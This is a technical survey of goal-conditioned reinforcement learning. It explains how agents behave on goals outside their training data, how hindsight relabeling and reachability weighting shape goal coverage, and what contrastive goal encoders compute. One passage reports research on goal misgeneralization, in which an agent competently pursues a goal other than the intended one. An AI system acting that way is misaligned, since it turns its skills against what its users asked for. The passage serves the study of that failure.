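# Learned goal representations in reinforcement learning: what agents do with goals outside their training data

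## Goal-conditioned agents and the kinds of unseen goal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act from rewards. In the standard form of the problem, the reward describes one task, and the agent learns only that task. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent takes two inputs, the current state of its surroundings and a goal that can change from one run to the next. The goal might be a location in a maze, a target position for an object, or a photograph of the desired scene. No training set covers every goal that a user may later ask for. How the agent handles an unseen goal depends on what it learned from its training goals and on how the new goal differs from them.

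### The formal setting

The agent acts in a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Goals come from a goal space G. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), now a common benchmark, lets any state serve as a goal, so G = S. This requires no knowledge of the domain, but each goal then describes the whole scene, including the robot's joints. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses narrower goals, such as the position of one object, and a known mapping m that extracts that position from the state. The reward is 1 when the squared distance between m(s) and the goal g is at most a threshold δ, and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, meaning that it is 0 in almost every state.

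A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) gives the probability of each action, given the state and the goal. The goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) gives the discounted reward that the policy can expect when it starts in s and pursues g:

V(s, g) = E[ r(s₀, g) + γ r(s₁, g) + γ² r(s₂, g) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. If the world is deterministic and the episode ends at the goal, a goal T steps away has the value γ to the power T. With γ = 0.99, that is 0.90 at 10 steps, 0.37 at 100 and 0.007 at 500. The value therefore measures closeness in time, but it changes little at long range. A goal 500 steps away has almost the same value as a goal the agent never reaches, which has a value of 0. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) instead uses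 a reward of −1 at every step and 0 on arrival, so maximizing the return means taking as few steps as possible.

In online training, the agent interacts with the environment as it learns, so it can try a goal, fail and correct its estimate. In offline training, it learns from a fixed dataset of trajectories collected by some other policy and has no further contact with the environment, so a wrong estimate for a goal missing from the data remains uncorrected until the agent is deployed. In both settings, hindsight relabeling often replaces the intended goals with states that a trajectory happened to reach. Online practice after offline training can correct some of these errors. Yang and colleagues trained agents offline on a pushing task with all starts and targets on the right side of a table, then let them practice online on both sides. Most of them learned faster than an agent that started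 from random weights.

### From a table of distances to a network

The idea of an agent with a changeable goal goes back to *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993), which introduced an algorithm called DG learning. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, describes the algorithm as filling in a table whose entry DG(s, a, g) estimates the number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. The entry is zero when s = g. Otherwise it equals one plus the smallest entry at the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The agent picks the action with the smallest entry for its current state and goal. A single observed step can update the entries for every goal, because an action's effect does not depend on the agent's goal. With these updates, DG learning needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary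 Q-learning, the standard single-goal method, when goals changed.

However, the table needs one entry for every combination of state, action and goal, so even a world with 1,000 states and four actions requires four million entries if every state can be a goal. The table also cannot generalize, because the entries for one goal are not linked to those for neighboring goals. An entry that is never updated keeps its initial value, typically zero, which in a table of distances means that the agent has already reached the goal.

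In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with a learned function V(s, g; θ), where θ is the weights of a neural network. In their preferred design, one network turns the state into a vector, another turns the goal into a vector, and a simple operation such as the dot product combines the two into a value. They hoped that similar goals would receive similar vectors and therefore similar values, including goals outside the training set. This worked in a small grid world when they trained on a random half of the possible goals and tested on the other half. A harder test used a maze of four rooms, with training goals in three rooms and test goals in the fourth. Policy quality for the test goals was 24%, on a scale where random movement scores 0 and optimal behavior scores 100. The training setup made this test easier, because it included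 states in the fourth room, though no goals there, and the network learned from correct values instead of having to estimate them from experience.

Current agents keep the same basic path. In the notation of Sakib and colleagues, lightly adapted, it is

π(a | s, g) = h( I( s, ψ(g) ) ).

The goal encoder ψ maps the raw goal g to a latent goal ψ(g). An interface I then combines the latent goal with the state. Nearly all published methods do this by concatenating the two vectors and passing them through a few network layers. The action head h converts the result into an action. A failure on an unseen goal can begin at any of these points, not only in the encoder. When Sakib and colleagues gave maze agents an exact, precomputed goal representation instead of a learned one, success hardly changed on most tasks. Adding features of the agent's own position to the state raised success from 32% to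 84% on one large maze.

The network produces an action for any goal in the right format, such as a vector of the right length or an image of the right size. It multiplies, adds and applies nonlinear functions to the input numbers, and its last layer turns the result into a probability distribution over actions or a motor command. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the pairs of state and goal in the data, but does not directly constrain the output for other pairs. The network has no output to indicate that a goal is unfamiliar unless a designer adds one.

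How well a policy handles goals outside its training data depends partly on that data. Yang and colleagues show this with a point that moves on a plane, where the best policy is to head straight for the goal. The training trajectories lay mostly in the upper half of a circle of radius 10, and the test goals lay all the way around circles of radius 10 and 20. A policy trained by plain imitation handled the new goals well when it learned from clean expert data, but it fitted the noise and failed when the data was noisy.

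A more expressive network does not guarantee success on unseen goals either. In *Bilinear Flow Policy*, Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots by imitation and found that a standard generative policy succeeded on 30% of trials with unseen goals. Replacing its simple network with a Transformer lowered this to 20%, although all the trained variants succeeded on 94% to 99% of trials with familiar goals. Their own method retrieves a training example and predicts the action from that example and the difference between it and the new request. It succeeded on 79% of trials with unseen goals, so most of these trials were achievable.

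### Support over pairs of state and goal

The policy takes both a state and a goal as input, so training coverage is defined over state-goal pairs. In discrete spaces, the goal support is the set of pairs (s, g) that have nonzero probability in training. In continuous spaces, where any single point has probability zero, it is the set of pairs whose every neighborhood has nonzero probability. Pairs outside this set are out of support. Yang et al. and Jung et al. both define the shift between training and testing over state-goal pairs.

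A list of training goals would overstate the data's coverage because it omits the states paired with each goal. Suppose that the data contain 1,000 cube positions, each of which occurs somewhere as a start and somewhere as a goal. These positions form a million possible start-goal pairs, so 50,000 distinct training pairs would cover only 5% of them, even though every goal would be on the list. The pair also changes as the agent moves, so an episode that begins with a pair covered by the training data can reach a state that training never combined with that goal.

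Unseen goals differ in what is new about them. Suppose a robot arm pushes colored cubes around a table that holds a round tray and a square tray.

| Case | What training contained | Request at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar goal, new start | Red cubes pushed to the round tray, always from its right | The same tray, with the red cube on its left |
| Goal farther away | Pushes of at most 20 cm, all over the table | A push of 60 cm between two familiar spots |
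| Value outside the trained range | Targets 10 to 40 cm from the base of the arm | A target at 45 cm, a short push from the cube |
| New combination of familiar attributes | Red cubes to both trays, blue cubes to the round tray only | The blue cube to the square tray |
| Infeasible goal | Red cubes to the round tray, many times | The same tray, after the red cube has fallen to the floor |

An agent may face a **familiar goal from a new start**. If the start also occurs in the data, paired with other goals, the agent may succeed by stitching, which means joining parts of different training trajectories. For example, it could combine a recorded push from the left of the table to the middle with another from the middle to the tray. Yang and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the training starts and targets all lay on the right. When the cube started on the left and the target was on the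 right, their best method succeeded in 79% of trials, down from 96% when both were on the right. Plain imitation fell from 79% to 34%. Because the data contained no left-hand starts, these figures measure tolerance of new starts more than stitching.

**Goal farther away.** In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) isolate the effect of distance by keeping every state familiar. They define a policy as having horizon generalization if optimal behavior on all start-goal pairs closer than some distance c implies optimal behavior on all pairs. They prove that such policies exist, under assumptions that include competence at short range everywhere in the state space. In the cube example, that assumption would fail if the arm had never practiced even short pushes on some patch of the table. Yang and colleagues also report a near-to-far pushing test, on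 which their best method dropped from 97% to 78%, but the far targets were absent from training, so both distance and unfamiliar positions could have contributed to the drop.

A goal can contain a single **value outside the trained range**, so the encoder has to extrapolate, though the required movement may be short and easy. Yang and colleagues trained a picking arm on low targets and tested it on high ones. Success fell from 99% to 78% with their best method and from 72% to 3% with plain imitation.

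**New combination of familiar attributes.** The training data includes the color and the tray, but never together. Such goals soon outnumber any dataset. One OGBench puzzle has 24 two-state buttons and therefore more than 16 million configurations. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) uses "compositional generalization" for unseen tasks that require combining existing knowledge, and tests it on stitching problems. Stitching, such as joining two recorded pushes, is a different skill from separating color from destination. If an agent has learned to treat "blue" as another word for the round tray, being able to stitch does not help it separate the two.

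**Infeasible goal.** In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) call a target feasible within τ steps if the policy has more than zero probability of reaching it from the current state in that time. A goal is infeasible in the strict sense if it fails this test for every policy and every τ. Some infeasible goals match no possible state of the world, such as two cubes in exactly the same place. Others are real states that can no longer be reached from the current one. In a small game that Zhao and colleagues built, an agent that picks up a sword can never put it down, so it can't reach any state without the sword, including those it has just left. Infeasibility is therefore separate from support. The fallen cube makes the most familiar request in the table impossible, while the 60 cm push may be possible even though training never included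 one.

Real requests often combine several of these cases. A far target, for example, is often also out of range, and a benchmark score alone does not show which difference caused a failure.

### Three outcomes

An agent given an unseen goal may reach it, or its behavior may break down, so that the arm jitters, stalls or knocks the cube off the table. The agent may also competently reach a different goal. For example, when asked to put the blue cube in the square tray, it may smoothly slide the red cube there instead.

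*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability generalization, in which the agent no longer acts competently. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps the skills it learned in training but uses them in a new situation to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The training reward fixed the intended goal for the agents in that paper, whereas a goal-conditioned agent receives its intended goal at run time.

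They argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent causes accidents while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states. The danger depends on how much the agent can do, and a cube in the wrong tray is harmless. But a success rate counts both failures as zero, which is a reason to record more than success. Plain imitation missed 97% of the high targets in the picking test, and we can't tell from that figure whether the arm flailed or placed the object at a familiar height. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this ambiguity in their maze experiments by recording which of two objects the agent reaches first, or that it reaches neither within 200 steps.

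## Choosing the training goals: what hindsight relabeling covers and omits

The goals an agent practices determine its goal support. If a designer commands goals from a list and the reward is sparse, an agent that never reaches a goal gets the same reward whatever it does, so it learns very little. Hindsight relabeling avoids this by taking training goals from the states the agent reached. The goal support then depends more on the agent's past behavior than on the designer's list.

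### How relabeling works

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced hindsight relabeling with a task in which the agent must make a string of n bits match a target. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the strings match. A string of 40 bits has about a trillion settings, so an agent that flips bits at random will practically never get any other reward. DQN, a standard deep-learning version of Q-learning, solved the task only up to 13 bits without relabeling, but up to 50 bits with it.

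A corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, illustrates the procedure. An agent starts in cell 0, is told to reach cell 9, moves right one cell per step, and runs out of time in cell 6. It stores each step as a transition, which records the state, action, reward, next state and goal. The last transition is (5, right, −1, 6) with goal 9, and all six rewards are −1.

The algorithm then picks a substitute goal that the agent reached, such as cell 6, and recomputes the reward of every step for that goal. The step from cell 5 to cell 6 now earns 0, while the five earlier steps still earn −1. The algorithm keeps both the original and relabeled versions in memory. When the agent trains on the relabeled version, its estimate for cell 5 improves first, then its estimate for cell 4, because each estimate depends on the one for the next state.

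The substitution is legitimate because the goal affects which action the agent chooses, but not what the action does. Kaelbling's table could update every goal from one step for the same reason. Relabeling needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose, because the agent was heading for cell 9, not cell 6. It also needs a mapping from each state to a goal that the state satisfies, which is trivial in the corridor. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) turns Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and dungeon exploration, into a benchmark with 512 goals, where one state can satisfy many goals at once. An agent may hold two pieces of wood while it stands next to a tree, and a single substitute goal leaves the other one unused.

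### The original strategies and current recipes

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways to pick the substitute goal. The "final" strategy uses the last state of the episode. "Future" draws k random states that come after the transition in the same episode, and "episode" draws k random states from anywhere in that episode. "Random" draws k states from all those the agent has encountered so far in training.

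They tested these strategies on a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Without relabeling, their learning algorithm solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rare states helped slightly, and only with sliding. The final, future and episode strategies all solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly, whatever the value of k, but the random strategy did not. Only the future strategy, with k at 4 or 8, came close to perfect on sliding. Larger values of k made performance worse because too few transitions kept their original goal. At k = 4, 80% of stored transitions carry a substitute goal, and *GCHR* (2025), a method for online training, still keeps the relabeled share at or below 80%.

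These experiments tested agents on goals from the same regions used in training, so they provide little evidence about unseen goals. The training data was also narrow. The lifting policy succeeded in only 2 of 5 trials on a physical robot because it had trained on exact box positions, while the camera's estimates contained small errors. After retraining with noise in the observations, it succeeded in all 5.

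Recent offline methods still sample goals from future states but mix in other sources, regularly including random states, which did worst on their own in 2017. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses the current state as the goal with probability 0.2 to provide immediate rewards, a future state of the same trajectory with probability 0.5 to capture long-horizon returns, and a random state from the dataset with probability 0.3 to broaden coverage. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same proportions. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) describes a mixture with a fourth source, a uniform draw from the later states of the trajectory.

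The form of the goals matters as well as their source. An agent trained only on complete target states never practices goals that specify one object's position and leave everything else open. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) therefore also samples which coordinates of the relabeled state must match, and keeps some goals that require every coordinate to match.

### The distribution of relabeled goals

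Most of these recipes choose the future state with a geometric distribution. Starting from a transition, the algorithm steps forward along the trajectory. At each later state it stops with probability 1 − γ and continues with probability γ. To stop at the k-th state, it has to continue k − 1 times and then stop, so

P(goal is k steps ahead) = (1 − γ) γ^(k−1), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The average goal is 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, and the probability that a goal is more than k steps ahead is γ^k. The probability of choosing a goal falls with distance at the same rate as the discount in the value function, so training concentrates on the distances that affect the return most. With γ = 0.99, the average goal is 100 steps ahead, half of all goals lie within 69 steps, and fewer than 1% lie more than 500 steps ahead.

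Suppose a dataset consists of many copies of the walk from cell 0 to cell 6, and γ is 0.5 to keep the numbers simple. A draw that would run past the end of the trajectory takes the last state instead. For a transition that starts in cell 0, the relabeled goals have the following probabilities.

| Goal | Geometric future | Random state from the dataset | Mixture of 0.2 current, 0.5 future, 0.3 random |
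|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 (current) | 0 | 0.143 | 0.243 |
| Cell 1 | 0.500 | 0.143 | 0.293 |
| Cell 2 | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0.168 |
| Cell 3 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.105 |
| Cell 4 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.074 |
| Cell 5 | 0.031 | 0.143 | 0.058 |
| Cell 6 | 0.031 | 0.143 | 0.058 |
| Cells 7 to 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A goal one step ahead is chosen with probability 0.5, and a goal five steps ahead with probability 0.03. Random goals make the probabilities more even, but cells 7 to 9 stay at zero in every column because all three sources copy states from the same data, which doesn't include those cells.

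The corridor has 90 ordered pairs of different cells. Future relabeling covers 21 of them, all with the goal to the right of the agent. Adding random goals covers 15 more, all with the goal to the left, for a total of 36. The other 54 either involve a cell the agent never visited or start from cell 6, where every recording stops.

### Errors that follow from the gaps

For cells 7 to 9, the relabeled data contains neither a success nor a failure. A network may still choose the correct action for these goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues expected that relabeling with a powerful network would let an agent reach goals it had never observed, and in the corridor, moving right was correct for every higher-numbered cell in the data. But a wall between cells 6 and 7 would have produced exactly the same data if the walks happened to end there. The network's output for cell 9 therefore depends on how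 it extrapolates, and nothing in training checks that extrapolation.

The original method also keeps the commanded goal. If someone commanded cell 9, it appears in memory, but with a reward of −1 at every step. Those examples push the estimate for cell 9 toward −1/(1 − γ), the value of a goal that the agent never reaches. The pair is then inside the goal support, but it is still impossible to tell from the data whether the goal is hard or infeasible.

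*Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2025) proves that relabeling can give no help with a goal the agent has not yet reached. In its example, an agent fills in a list of yes-or-no choices and learns only at the end whether the whole list is a valid solution. The first K choices belong to K independent subproblems, each with one right answer. After a failed attempt, relabeling uses the partial lists along the way and the final state "False" as substitute goals. The agent's initial estimates are already correct for both, so neither helps it find out which choice was wrong. On average, the agent needs at least 2^(K − 1) attempts, or about a million for 21 subproblems.

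The theorem assumes an idealized learner that initially favors the wrong option at each choice, so it doesn't predict results on typical robot tasks. Pinon and colleagues also note that more abstract goals might avoid the problem. A goal such as "subproblem 3 solved" would show which part of a failed attempt went right.

Distant goals are in the data but rare. The longest tasks in the humanoid maze of Park and colleagues take about 3,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, geometric sampling would almost never produce a goal that far ahead, even from a recording long enough to contain one. The agent has to build its long-range estimates by chaining shorter ones, and any errors add up. Choosing uniformly among future states selects distant goals more often, but it can't select goals beyond the end of a recording.

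Future relabeling also produces few examples of failure. Individual steps still earn −1, but the trajectory always reaches the substitute goal. An agent trained only on such goals has no reason to assign a low value to a goal it can't reach. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model trained only on future states is never trained on goals that lie in the past, such as the states before the agent picked up the sword in their sword game. Short episodes make the problem worse because each one covers only a small part of the state space.

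### When the goal itself is missing

Data collection can also omit actions taken from the goal, because many environments end an episode as soon as the agent reaches it. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Dueling World Models*, in a 13-by-13 grid divided into four rooms. Their system encodes each observation as a vector, predicts the next vector for each possible action, and plans by searching for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is the goal.

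In 200,000 recorded transitions, the state in which the agent stands on the goal never appeared as a starting state. When Li and colleagues decoded a position from the encoder's vector for that state, the error was 10.5 cells, compared with about 0.005 for all other cells. No imagined plan could end at the goal, and planning success was 0.00. The usual checks of prediction and position accuracy looked perfect because they used states from the same data. The researchers then let only the data-collecting policy walk through the goal instead of stopping there, and success rose to 1.00 in every run.

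The system plans with a learned model and does not use hindsight relabeling, so the result doesn't measure how often relabeling agents fail in this way. A relabeling agent could at least receive the final state as a substitute goal, but it would still have no data on what to do from there. That data matters if the task is to stay at the goal or continue to another one. Current-state goals would not provide it either, because they are copied from recorded starting states, and the final state was never a starting state.

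The fix is easy when the designer controls data collection. Matthews and colleagues give the agent a new goal as soon as it reaches the old one, and the next attempt starts from that state. With a fixed dataset, a designer can at least count how often each type of goal state appears as the start of a transition.

### Random goals from other trajectories

Taking goals from other trajectories adds new pairs of familiar states. Park and colleagues call this benefit "goal stitching". A robot arm can learn to move two objects in a single episode from two recordings that each show it moving one of them. Goal stitching helps even when every recording is optimal, because no single recording covers the combined task.

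Some of the new pairs have goals that can't be reached, so they supply the missing examples of failure. Zhao and colleagues took half of their training goals from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from a model that generates goals. They took the most from the same episode because nearby goals matter most, and with a fixed amount of training, every distant pair leaves less for nearby ones.

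However, a random goal that the agent never reaches in the data may still be feasible. In the corridor data, no walk goes left, so an offline agent learns that it can't reach cell 2 from cell 5, even though three steps left would get it there. An offline agent trained on random goals learns what the recorded actions can achieve, but these goals add no states that the recordings lack.

They can also damage the policy, as Yang and Pajarinen (2025) explain in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*. Suppose one recording shows a left turn at a junction to reach A and another shows a right turn to reach B. Relabeling the left turn with goal B pairs a reachable goal with a poor action. Many offline algorithms pull the policy toward recorded actions to keep it away from untested ones, so the policy learns to turn left when the user asks for B.

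### Weighting goals by reachability

Yang and Pajarinen keep the random goals but give more weight to those that look reachable. Their classifier estimates whether a goal is reachable from a given state and action. It uses future states from the same trajectory as positive examples and random goals as unlabeled ones. Some random goals may be reachable by stitching, and treating them all as negative would teach the classifier to reject those. To correct for this, the training loss assumes that half of the pairs are reachable.

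The classifier's only input is Q(s, a, g), the agent's own estimate of the return for goal g after action a in state s. Its output C is a score between 0 and 1, and each random goal gets a weight proportional to

w(s, a, g) = exp( C( Q(s, a, g) ) ).

The exponential keeps every weight above zero, so a goal that the classifier wrongly rejects still gets some training. It also limits how much the weights can differ. Since C lies between 0 and 1, w lies between 1 and about 2.7 before normalization, so the most promising goal gets less than three times the weight of the least promising one.

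The weighting was tested on six simulated tasks with a robot arm or hand. When half of the data came from experts and half from random movement, it raised the average score of TD3BC, an offline algorithm with an imitation term, from 28.2 to 34.2 on pushing and from 32.8 to 49.4 on one block-rotation task. The score of MCQ, another offline algorithm, barely changed on pushing, from 38.0 to 38.1.

When only a tenth of the data came from experts, TD3BC rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on the pushing task but fell from 17.9 to 17.5 on the block task. The paper concludes that the benefit shrinks as expert data becomes scarce, which fits the block task, but the benefit grew on the pushing task.

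The method only reweights goals already in the training distribution, so cells 7 to 9 would keep a probability of zero. It also depends on the estimates it is meant to improve. If the Q estimate for a reachable goal is too low, that goal gets less weight, and the error takes longer to correct.

The method seems to conflict with the advice of Zhao and colleagues, who recommend including unreachable goals in training. The two are compatible if different parts of the agent are trained on different goals. Training on impossible goals does little to improve a policy, but a model that predicts whether a goal is feasible needs examples of impossible ones.

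### Updating every goal, and exploring further

When the list of goals is finite, an agent can learn about every goal from every transition instead of choosing a substitute goal. The network of Matthews and colleagues outputs values for all 512 Craftax goals at once. Training it was only 34% slower than learning about a single goal, whereas relabeling each transition for every goal would have been 264 times slower still. On the full game, ordinary hindsight relabeling improved their base algorithm only marginally. The all-goals network did much better, especially as a teacher for a standard goal-conditioned network.

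Even so, the combined agent failed at many goals. After a billion steps, one version succeeded in 90% of attempts to collect 10 to 14 pieces of wood, 7% of attempts to collect 15 to 19, and 0% of attempts to collect 20 to 24. If the agent never reaches a goal, updating on that goal can't give it an example of success. An all-goals network on its own also can't pursue a goal outside its list of 512, because it has no output for that goal.

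Only new experience can add states to the support. In the corridor, a single walk to cell 9 would give cells 7 to 9 a nonzero probability under any of the strategies. Online relabeling adds some new states by itself, because an agent that gets better at reaching nearby goals travels farther, and the states it reaches become harder training goals.

The choice of commanded goals matters too. In the lifting task, Andrychowicz and colleagues at first had to start half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found this was unnecessary if some of the commanded goals were on the table instead of in the air.

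Without relabeling, the exploration bonus for rare states did little to help the robot arm, so reaching new states is not enough if the agent can't learn from them. An agent trained offline can't explore at all, and no amount of exploration will produce a successful example of an infeasible goal.

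## Training a contrastive goal encoder and predicting its output for an unseen goal

Hindsight relabeling pairs a state with a goal the agent later reached. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains a goal encoder directly on these pairs, with no reward signal. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) derives what the trained encoders compute for goals in the data. The derivation also shows which goals this result does not cover.

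### Two encoders and a classification task

One network, φ(s, a), turns a state and an action into a vector of the same length as the latent goal ψ(g). As in the design of Schaul and colleagues, a dot product combines the two, here into the score

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g).

The encoders learn to tell goals that followed a state and action from goals that did not. For each recorded pair (s, a), the algorithm draws a positive goal g⁺ from later in the same trajectory, with the geometric distribution that hindsight relabeling uses. It draws a negative goal g⁻ from the future of a randomly chosen state and action. In practice, one batch supplies both, because the positive goal of each example serves as a negative goal for all the others. Training maximizes the average of

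log σ( f(s, a, g⁺) ) + log( 1 − σ( f(s, a, g⁻) ) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sum grows when the positive goal's score rises and when the negative goal's score falls.

The policy then learns to choose high-scoring actions, using random states from memory as goals. Offline versions add an imitation term. In the original design, the policy is a separate network that receives the raw goal, so ψ shapes its behavior only during training. Other versions feed ψ(g) to the policy, so the goal encoder also processes unseen goals at run time.

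### What the best possible score measures

Let p(g | s, a) be the probability that a positive draw for (s, a) yields goal g, and let p(g) be the probability that a negative draw yields it. With equal numbers of positive and negative draws, g contributes the following to the average objective for (s, a):

p(g | s, a) log σ(f) + p(g) log( 1 − σ(f) ).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to f is zero, which gives p(g | s, a)(1 − σ(f)) = p(g) σ(f). Since σ(f) / (1 − σ(f)) = exp(f), the best score is

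f*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ].

Suppose a goal g makes up 1% of negative draws, 4% of positive draws after a left turn and 0.5% of positive draws after a right turn. The optimal scores are log(4/1) = 1.39 for left and log(0.5/1) = −0.69 for right. Both ratios have the same denominator, p(g), here 1%, so the score ranks actions by p(g | s, a), the discounted probability of being at g later. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues show that this probability equals a goal-conditioned value function whose reward is proportional to the probability of reaching g on the next step.

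The ranking has limits even for familiar goals. The probability describes the behavior in the data, averaged over whatever goals the agent was pursuing, so it isn't the chance that a policy aiming for g would reach g.

Many implementations also use a different loss, InfoNCE, which trains the network to pick the true goal out of a batch. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, point out that the best score then contains an extra term c(s, a). This term can differ between actions and change their ranking, so implementations add a penalty to limit it. The problem disappears if the network instead picks the true state and action for a given goal, because the extra term then depends only on the goal.

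Li, Duan and colleagues found another error in how the standard method handles tasks where a fall or collision ends the episode. The method draws goals only from the states before the failure and gives every trajectory the same total weight. With γ = 0.99, a trajectory with ten steps left should get 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of the weight of one that never ends, so the standard method overweights it about tenfold. With this corrected, agents spent at least as much time at the goal as before in all twelve tasks, and much more in nine.

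### Where the guarantee ends

The ratio is defined only when p(g) is nonzero. Positive and negative goals come from the same trajectories, so for a state that never occurs in them, the numerator and denominator are both zero. Each possible case occurs in the corridor from the discussion of relabeling, where every recorded walk runs from cell 0 to cell 6 and γ is 0.5.

| State, action and goal | p(g \| s, a) | p(g) | Best score |
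|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, move right, goal cell 3 | 0.5 | 0.146 | 1.23 |
| Cell 5, move right, goal cell 2 | 0 | 0.125 | Minus infinity |
| Any recorded cell and action, goal cell 9 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

Training pushes the score for reaching cell 2 from cell 5 as low as it can, because cell 2 appears only as a negative goal for cell 5. As with random goals in relabeling, a goal that the agent could reach only by stitching looks unreachable. Lawson and colleagues attribute a weakness of standard contrastive reinforcement learning to this. They replaced a quarter of the goals used to train the score with goals from a generative model, which predicts where a mixture of the recorded behaviors could lead, and the overall benchmark score on a set of OGBench tasks rose from 4 to 36.

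Cell 9 has zero weight as a goal in both terms of the objective, so its score does not affect the average objective. The output for this goal depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights and the updates it received for other goals.

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues prove that one round of training makes the policy at least approximately as good as before, but only for goals that have a nonzero probability of being commanded. The proof also assumes a finite set of states and actions, a score learned without error, and a filter that discards some training examples. They left the filter out of their main experiments because it could hurt performance.

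### How the form of the encoder decides the output

Two constructed examples show how much the architecture matters. They are arithmetic, not measurements of trained agents.

In the first example, the goal is a position on a line, the training goals run from 0 to 10, and the encoder is ψ(g) = tanh(g/5). The function tanh approaches 1 as its input grows.

| Goal | In the training range? | Latent goal |
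|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0.000 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.762 |
| 10 | Yes, at the edge | 0.964 |
| 15 | No | 0.995 |
| 20 | No | 0.999 |

Positions 0 to 10 span 0.964 in latent space, while positions 10 to 20 span only 0.035. Suppose a policy maps latent goals to positions correctly up to 10 and continues at the same slope beyond it. It would map the latent goal for 15 to position 12.2 and the one for 20 to position 12.5. The agent would go to almost the same place for both goals, and it might move there smoothly.

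The second example uses goals on a plane and a linear encoder whose output is rescaled to length 1. Goals (1, 1) and (2, 2) both become (0.707, 0.707), because rescaling removes their difference in length. Every goal on the same ray from the origin gets the same vector, which is an exact case of goal aliasing. Many contrastive agents use unit-length vectors, including those in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026). Their encoders are nonlinear, so they can learn to separate goals on the same ray when the data contains both.

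Adding a constant to the linear encoder's output before rescaling reduces the problem for goals near the origin but helps less for distant ones. With the constant (1, 0), goals (1, 1) and (2, 2) become (0.894, 0.447) and (0.832, 0.555), which are easy to tell apart. But (10, 10) and (20, 20) become (0.740, 0.673) and (0.724, 0.690), and the outputs for goals farther in this direction get closer and closer to (0.707, 0.707).

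An encoder that extrapolates linearly gives distant goals different representations. For example, ψ(g) = g/5 maps goals 10, 15 and 20 to 2, 3 and 4. Networks built from rectified linear units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, behave similarly. Their output changes at a constant rate far enough along any straight line in the input space, unless a later step rescales it.

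The encoder can give two goals different vectors and still produce wrong scores. If φ(s, a) = 1 for some state and action, the linear encoder gives goal 10 a score of 2 and goal 20 a score of 4. If these scores were log ratios, the action would make goal 10 about 7 times as likely as a random draw does, and goal 20 about 55 times as likely. But the agent has never been to goal 20, and its score is higher only because the line has a positive slope. The agent may still choose the correct action, as in the corridor.

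### What happens to a goal that stays unvisited

During online training, the scores keep changing even while the goal remains unvisited. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue a single goal throughout training, usually for a long time before they first reach it. All the learned vectors have length 1. The paper proves that if φ(s, a) matches the average vector of the states that follow, the policy maximizes the discounted sum of ψ(s) · ψ(g) along its path. The agent therefore seeks states whose vectors resemble the goal's, wherever those states are.

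They also prove that if ψ(g) stays fixed, training drives the score φ(s, a) · ψ(g) to zero for every state and action in the data. At the start of training, nearly all vectors are alike, so they share a large component in the direction of ψ(g). This component doesn't help the classifier tell states apart, and it uses up part of each vector's fixed length, so training removes it. Unvisited states still look like the goal, so the agent moves on to them, which makes the method good at exploring. Once all the scores in the data reach zero, however, they give no reason to prefer one recorded action over another.

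To check this, the researchers gave an agent in a four-room grid a random vector in place of a real goal. The states' vectors started close to the random vector and gradually moved until they were at right angles to it. The vectors for states in the room the agent visited first were the first to move.

In another test, the researchers moved the agent's starting point closer to a real goal partway through training. The agent went to the nearest region that resembled the goal in latent space, even when a shorter path led straight to the goal. The researchers also gave a patch of floor the same vector as the goal. The agent visited the room with the patch much more often and frequently detoured through the patch on runs that did reach the goal.

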